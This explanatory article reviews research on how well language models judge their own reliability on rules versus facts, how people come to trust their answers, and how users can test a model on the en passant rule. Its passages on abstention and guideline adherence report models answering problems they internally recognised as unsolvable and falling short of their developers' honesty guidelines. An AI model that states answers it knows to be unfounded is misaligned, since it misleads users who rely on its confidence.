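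Good calibration on factual questions doesn't necessarily carry over to rules. A model may be justifiably 95% sure of a rule's wording, but it must also recognize that the rule applies, read the situation correctly and carry out each step to settle a case. If it gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, it will get about 77% of cases right (0.95⁵). Occasional slips similarly made most of GPT-4o's tax answers wrong. In this example, a model that was also 95% confident in its final answers would be overconfident by about 18 percentage points.

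Mistakes about rules also repeat. A wrong date usually affects one answer, but a model that has learned the false rule that a king may castle out of check will give a wrong answer with high confidence whenever the question comes up.

### Training on trivia, testing on arithmetic

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they could see the options. The models also wrote their own answers and judged whether each was true. Answers that the largest models rated as probably true were much more likely to be right than their answers in general. However, the models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, and their ratings were poorly calibrated unless the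 prompt included examples.

In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were right as the target. They then tested the model's predictions on other kinds of task. The table shows its discrimination scores and those of a second model, which was trained on every task in the table except the word problems.

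| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained model predicted which sums it would get right even better than it predicted which trivia questions it would get right, perhaps because long sums look hard. Its predictions were much worse for code and word problems, where the difficulty is less obvious. Outside trivia, its percentages were also often far off, mostly too low. What the model learned about its factual recall therefore carried over only partly to tasks that require a procedure.

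### Recall and problem-solving in newer models

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each model estimated its chance of being right before attempting each problem and again after answering it. The arrows in the table run from the first estimate to the second.

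| Questions | GPT-5.4, calibration error | Claude, calibration error | GPT-5.4, discrimination | Claude, discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.567 → 0.606 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.719 → 0.751 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.679 → 0.690 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

Both models' confidence estimates were less well calibrated on mathematics and logic than on trivia, although GPT-5.4's estimates distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better there than on trivia. Solving the problem first usually improved the estimates, but it made Claude's calibration on the logic puzzles considerably worse.

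Two features of the test make the comparison between recall and problem-solving less clear. Kale limited each output to 450 tokens, which is probably too short for many puzzles and proofs. A cut-off solution would count as a failure that the model had no basis for predicting. The sets may also differ in difficulty, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adjust their confidence too little when tasks get harder. A set of very hard trivia questions might therefore produce the same large errors as the puzzles.

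Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by cause. Confidence was highest for "hallucinated knowledge" (84% before solving and 76% after), a category that included invented facts and misused theorems. It was lowest for flawed reasoning. This suggests that models are surer of a wrong rule than of a right rule they have misapplied, which would make misstated rules harder to notice. But the annotators were looking for answers that "confidently" invented something, so the definition may have produced part of the difference.

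In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older model, 20 times whether it could answer each question and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. Its discrimination was 0.731 on general knowledge and 0.630 on mathematics, the reverse of the order for GPT-5.4. Gemini Flash scored 0.474 on legal tasks from LegalBench, slightly worse than guessing. Taken with Kale's results, these findings provide no consistent evidence that models discriminate better on recall than on procedures, or the other way round.

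The models seem to have judged mainly how hard a question looked, and may not have been assessing themselves at all. Moran and Whiting found that the average of 20 models' yes-or-no predictions was a better guide to GPT-4o's success in mathematics (0.742) than GPT-4o's own prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly reports that when models read a record of their own past behaviour, they predicted what they would do less accurately than another model that read the same record.

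Reasoning models at first seemed to be an exception in mathematics, but many of them had solved the problem when asked only whether they could. This is a sensible way to predict success, because a model that gets stuck has evidence that the problem is too hard for it. But a model can also apply a wrong rule, reach an answer without any trouble, and predict success.

None of these studies compares facts with rules in the same subject. A test using the card game Magic could ask a model about the text of cards, the general rules, and new situations with the full state of the game written out. The experimenter would choose questions so that the model got about 70% of each set right, allow it enough tokens to finish, and record its confidence before and after each answer. If the model was well calibrated on card text but overconfident about new situations, neither a difference in difficulty nor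 a lack of tokens could explain the result.

### Predictions about longer tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how well models predict their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success, though most could tell the easier tasks from the harder ones better than chance. The researchers turned reasoning off for these tasks so that models could not solve them before predicting.

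They then gave the models multi-step software repairs and asked for a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work progressed, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Blind Spots* (2026) found that newer models also overestimated how often they would succeed at command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points.

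### A familiar name and a familiar subject

A circuit study by Lindsey and colleagues, published in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, suggests how a model can fail to notice a gap in its knowledge. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decided whether to answer questions about people and found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks it something. Claude declines to answer unless other features suppress this group.

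When the researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, it did not recognise the name and declined to answer. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied correctly. The researchers then activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, and Claude named a sport, apparently at random.

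The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to trigger an answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Claude replied that it did not know.

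This account is incomplete. The researchers got clear effects only when they changed the features far more than they vary naturally, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline to answer the question about Jordan.

The experiments were also about people, not rules. If familiarity with a subject works like familiarity with a name, it could produce a confident wrong rule. This is an inference, not a finding of the study. For example, suppose someone asks whether White may castle on the queen's side while a black piece attacks b1:

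1. The question contains familiar chess terms, which activate features for a well-known subject.
2. These features suppress the tendency to decline, whether or not the model has learned this detail of the rule.
3. The model now has to produce an answer. It has often read that attacked squares can prevent castling, and b1 lies between the king and the rook, so it confidently replies that castling is illegal.

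The correct answer is that White may castle if the other conditions hold. The rule about attacked squares applies only to the king, which moves from e1 to c1. Only the rook crosses b1.

If the inference is right, a model should decline to answer more often when asked about a rule of an obscure game than about a rule of chess, even if it is equally likely to get either rule wrong. Researchers could test this with pairs of rules that the model gets right equally often.

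Some of Kale's results fit the idea. On 201 questions about local events from news in Marathi, an Indian language, GPT-5.4's calibration error before answering was 0.421, about twice its error on trivia translated into Marathi. One question asked in which part of the city of Nashik a tribunal had halted tree-felling. A model may have learned a lot about the city but nothing about the ruling. However, the local questions also differed from the trivia in other ways, and Kale did not measure how familiar the names were.

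A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also affects the "unknown answer" signal. The signal therefore depends on more than whether names are familiar, and if a model represents a rule question as hard, that might sometimes counteract its familiarity with the subject.

### Declining, catching an error and correcting it

A model can avoid giving a wrong rule by declining to answer. If it gives a wrong rule, it can still catch the error when it reviews its work, and then it has to find the correct rule. A model may be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

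Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, any of which they could turn down. A model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model would fail about half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit, whereas GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Claude had mainly become more cautious and had hardly improved at telling which tasks it could do.

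More reasoning does not seem to make models better at declining questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on such questions, including mathematics problems with missing information. Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on the answerable problems, but the models declined the unanswerable ones no more often, and on one set less often. A system prompt that described when to decline helped. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models that they had recognized a problem as unsolvable, though they answered it anyway. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier. A rule the model has wrong may also be harder to notice than a missing number, because nothing is wrong with the question itself.

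The evidence on whether reasoning improves confidence ratings is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found an advantage for reasoning models on both trivia and harder exam questions. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found a consistent advantage on reasoning problems but not on factual ones. Barkan and colleagues found no advantage on long software repairs. This is probably because a reasoning model can work through a short question before rating its answer, but can't do the same for a long repair.

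Catching an error depends partly on who seems to have made it. In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), 14 open models without reasoning training saw the same planted mistake either in the user's message or as the start of their own answer. A model shown "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's message would correct it, but might let it stand in its own answer. Tsui calculated a "blind spot" for each model:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with its own error / success rate with the user's error)

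A model succeeds if it reaches the right final answer, so the measure combines catching the error with correcting it. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" straight after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The models evidently knew enough to correct many of these errors but didn't do so without a prompt. Tsui attributes this to training data, because ordinary sample answers rarely contain a correction, while those from reasoning models contain many. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

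Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported more optimistic results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They also planted errors in models' working, and found that open models often recovered, sometimes without mentioning the mistake. The two results are compatible, because models with a blind spot of 64.5% still correct their own planted errors about a third as often as they correct a user's.

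Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, though. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have made some of the other errors because they lacked the relevant knowledge, in which case attributing the errors to someone else could not help.

A wrong rule is likely to belong to this harder group. If a model has the castling rule wrong and lets a king castle out of check, it will apply the same rule when it reviews the move, and approve it. A model that has the rule right but overlooked the check has a real chance of catching the mistake on a second look. A separate checking pass should therefore help more with misapplied rules than with misstated ones, though none of these studies separates the two. Consistency on review also doesn't show that the rule is right, since DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself in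 the incoherence test but misused many concepts.

Models can also carry out a check badly. Several accepted many illegal chess positions even though their instructions listed what to look for. More encouragingly, MTG Bench's developer has the impression that models judge a Magic turn better than they play one, but this has not been measured.

A model that detects an error still has to correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures how well models detect, locate and correct errors. In its tests, weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. Stronger models may also get the easy problems right the first time, leaving only errors that are hard to correct.

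*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared several correction methods, including ones that use outside help. The methods often raised accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but reasoning models, which already do some checking as they work, gained little from them and took much longer.

When a model lacks the right information, looking it up is likely to help more than thinking longer. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models got 48.7% right, and longer reasoning made them more overconfident. A system that could search for evidence got 89.3% right. Searching should also help more than longer reasoning when a model has a rule wrong, provided something prompts it to search.

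## What people infer from a knowledgeable answer

When a model states a wrong rule without hedging, the user has to decide whether to check it, and many users will judge by the rest of the answer. If a chatbot correctly lists the world chess champions and gives the moves of the Ruy López, it seems safe to assume that it will also be right about when a king may castle.

The strength of this inference depends on how often someone who doesn't know the rules can still recite the facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all strangers know the rules of chess, and that 40% of those who do can recite the Ruy López, compared with 2% of those who don't. Then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02) ≈ 95% of strangers who can recite it know the rules. Now suppose that half of all language models have the castling rule right and half don't, but 99% of each group can recite the opening. A model that can recite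 it still has a 50% chance of having the rule right.

### From one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from a model's answers. In an online survey, participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses about questions from 79 tasks, from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

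For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs that seemed likely to change it. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise their estimates, and its discrimination score was 0.81. A simpler method that used only whether the answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. This suggests that people generalise more readily within a subject than between subjects. That is reasonable with human experts, but a language model can know a subject's facts and still get its rules wrong.

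People also seem to react more to mistakes than to successes. BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Users may therefore be less wary of a model that gets all the facts right than of one that makes an obvious factual mistake.

The researchers also published cases where a correct answer from Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, made participants more confident about a question it then got wrong. Llama 2 correctly answered what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on. It then failed to identify which of two narrators had done something clearly wrong, the one who stabbed a man in the heart or the one who took away his son's games. In another case, it correctly kept track of football players as they swapped positions but got an almost identical question wrong.

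### How a better model can do worse

A model can be at least as good as another on every question and still be worse in practice, because people choose what to ask it. For example, suppose two models each answer 100 questions about the history of chess correctly. The weaker one is obviously useless for anything else, so its owner asks it only about history. The stronger one also answers 100 questions about openings correctly, so its owner decides that it knows chess and asks it to rule on 100 disputed moves, but it gets only 40 of them right.

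All of the weaker model's answers were right, compared with 80% of the stronger model's. But the stronger model gave 140 more right answers and 60 wrong ones. Its owner is worse off only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times (140/60) as much harm as a right answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues penalized misplaced confidence when they compared eight real models. They used BERT to estimate *b*, the confidence a person would have in a model's answer after seeing its answer to another question. A right answer scored *b* and a wrong one scored *α*(1 − *b*), so misplaced confidence lowered the score more as *α* grew. Each value of *α* corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The table shows four of the models, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

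| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but the lowest at 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

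The table does show a reversal, but it is very small. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers count so heavily that the score is close to the average doubt people would have about them. By BERT's estimates, people would have given a wrong answer from any of these models a little over a 60% chance of being right, on average. GPT-4 was therefore only slightly more misleading than Alpaca, a far weaker model. The comparison also used just 500 sampled pairs of questions and assumed people had seen only one earlier answer. Someone who has used a model for months may judge it more accurately, or trust it too much.

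### Longer explanations

Users usually see an explanation along with the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge answers from explanations. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each was right. The first two models had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

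The models' internal confidence had discrimination scores, which measure how well right answers are told from wrong ones, between 0.746 and 0.781. People who read the ordinary explanations scored between 0.589 and 0.602, only a little better than guessing. They also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence, since the researchers included many that the models were unsure of, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half right. But it doesn't explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

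In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. The median length was 115 words for GPT-3.5's long explanations and 34 for its short ones. People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but were no better at spotting the wrong ones. Their average discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. Correct background facts might raise trust in a ruling in the same way, although the researchers did not test this.

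People were also much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". Among only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to internal confidence can't help when that confidence is misplaced, as it would be in a model that is sure of a false rule.

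A model told to sound unsure can also give bad reasons for doubt. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to express low confidence, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts stuck together.

Better warnings did not improve people's own answers. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to correct it. A warning about a rule is therefore most useful to someone who can look the rule up, which participants in this study could not do.

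### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and should not convey beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". It should never try to create a false impression, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements. But Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to give "watered-down, hedge-everything" help.

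Suppose a model is sure of the date a chess rule was introduced but unsure about one of the rule's conditions. By these standards, it should express doubt about that condition. If it gave the whole answer in the same confident tone, it would overstate its confidence in the rule. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would be little better, because the user still wouldn't know which sentence to check.

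Anthropic also asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning. Kale's results on mathematics and logic suggest that this is harder to achieve than reporting confidence faithfully.

OpenAI has similar aims. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm when a model makes a mistake in carrying out a task. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in questions about rules. For example, someone might ask why a king that has been in check can never castle. The king can castle later if it hasn't moved and the other conditions hold, so a model that made up a reason would confirm a false rule.

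Both companies present these documents as aims. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI calls its own document a target, not a claim about how its models already behave, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published guidelines and found consistent discrepancies. GPT-4.1's average adherence was 79%, as judged by another OpenAI model. That average covers many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 expressed doubt when it should have.

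### Testing a model on one rule

Users can also test a model on the particular rule they need, such as *en passant* in chess. Under this rule, when a pawn advances two squares and stops beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as if it had advanced only one.

1. **Ask for the rule.** The answer should include the two-square advance, the position of the two pawns, the square where the capturing pawn lands, and the requirement to capture immediately or not at all. Compare it with the official rules.
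2. **Set an ordinary case.** White has a king on e1 and a pawn on e5. Black has a king on e8 and moves a pawn from d7 to d5. May White capture it *en passant*? Yes. White's pawn moves to d6, and Black's pawn comes off d5.
3. **Set an exception.** White has a king on a5 and a pawn on e5. Black has a king on g8 and a rook on h5, and moves a pawn from d7 to d5. May White capture it? No. The capture would remove both pawns from row 5 and leave White's king exposed to the rook.
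4. **Alter the rule.** In an invented variant, a player may make the capture on either of their next two turns. Return to the position in step 2, but this time White replies by moving the king to e2, and Black moves the king to f7. May White capture now? Yes, although in ordinary chess it would be too late.
5. **Have a new session check the answers.** Open a new conversation, paste in the questions and answers as someone else's work, and ask the model to mark them. Change one answer to a wrong one first, to see whether the model simply approves everything.

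Listing the pieces in words makes the model less likely to misread the board. The model should give a reason and, where the capture is legal, the landing square, because random guessing would get all three yes-or-no answers right one time in eight.

A model that gets step 2 right and step 3 wrong may not have checked the king's safety. The user can test this by asking whether White's king would be in check after the capture. If the model answers no in step 4 because the capture is too late, it has probably defaulted to the ordinary rule.

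The new session matters because Tsui found that models are more likely to correct a mistake in a user's message than the same mistake in their own answer. The check can still miss errors. In the trivia experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's internal confidence came from a separate prompt in which it judged whether its own answer was true, and that confidence had a discrimination score of 0.781, well short of perfect. A new session of the same model may also rely on the same false rule that led to the wrong answer. Pasting in the official rule, or using another company's model, makes the check more independent.

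### What a pass establishes

A pass shows that the model can state the rule and apply it to a few varied cases. This is better evidence than a correct definition alone, but the cases are not a keystone, because nobody has a list of the ways a model might misunderstand *en passant*. Llama 2's failure on the second football question shows that success in one case doesn't guarantee success in a very similar one.

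Three cases are also too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that gets 80% of such cases right will pass all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Even 30 correct answers in a row would not rule out a fairly high error rate, because a model that fails one time in ten will do this about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

The result also doesn't extend to other rules of chess or to long games. *En passant* depends on the previous move, so a model that fails to track the game may get it wrong even if it has learned the rule correctly.

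A test result can also go out of date without the user noticing. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking time for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, and restored it on 4 February. When the company retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. It is therefore worth repeating a test after the model or reasoning setting changes.

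### When to use the rulebook or software

A short test is less useful when a wrong answer would do more harm. Someone who would lose 99 times as much from a wrong ruling as they would gain from a right one should rely on the model only if they are at least 99% sure its ruling is right. To be that confident, they would need to see it answer roughly 300 varied cases without an error, which takes much longer than reading the rule. A model that is right 99% of the time would get through 300 cases without an error only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

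The official text is also the better choice when a rule depends on the date or place, as tax and benefit rules often do. A model can still help find the relevant passage, but the user should read it because the reference may be wrong, as Martindale found with ChatGPT.

Software is better when someone must apply fixed rules many times or use one result to calculate the next. A chess program can check every move in a game, and tax software can copy a figure from one form to another without error. The user still has to enter the right facts, and the program's rules must be correct and up to date. If a rule requires judgement, software can't settle the question and the official text may not either, so an important decision calls for a qualified person.
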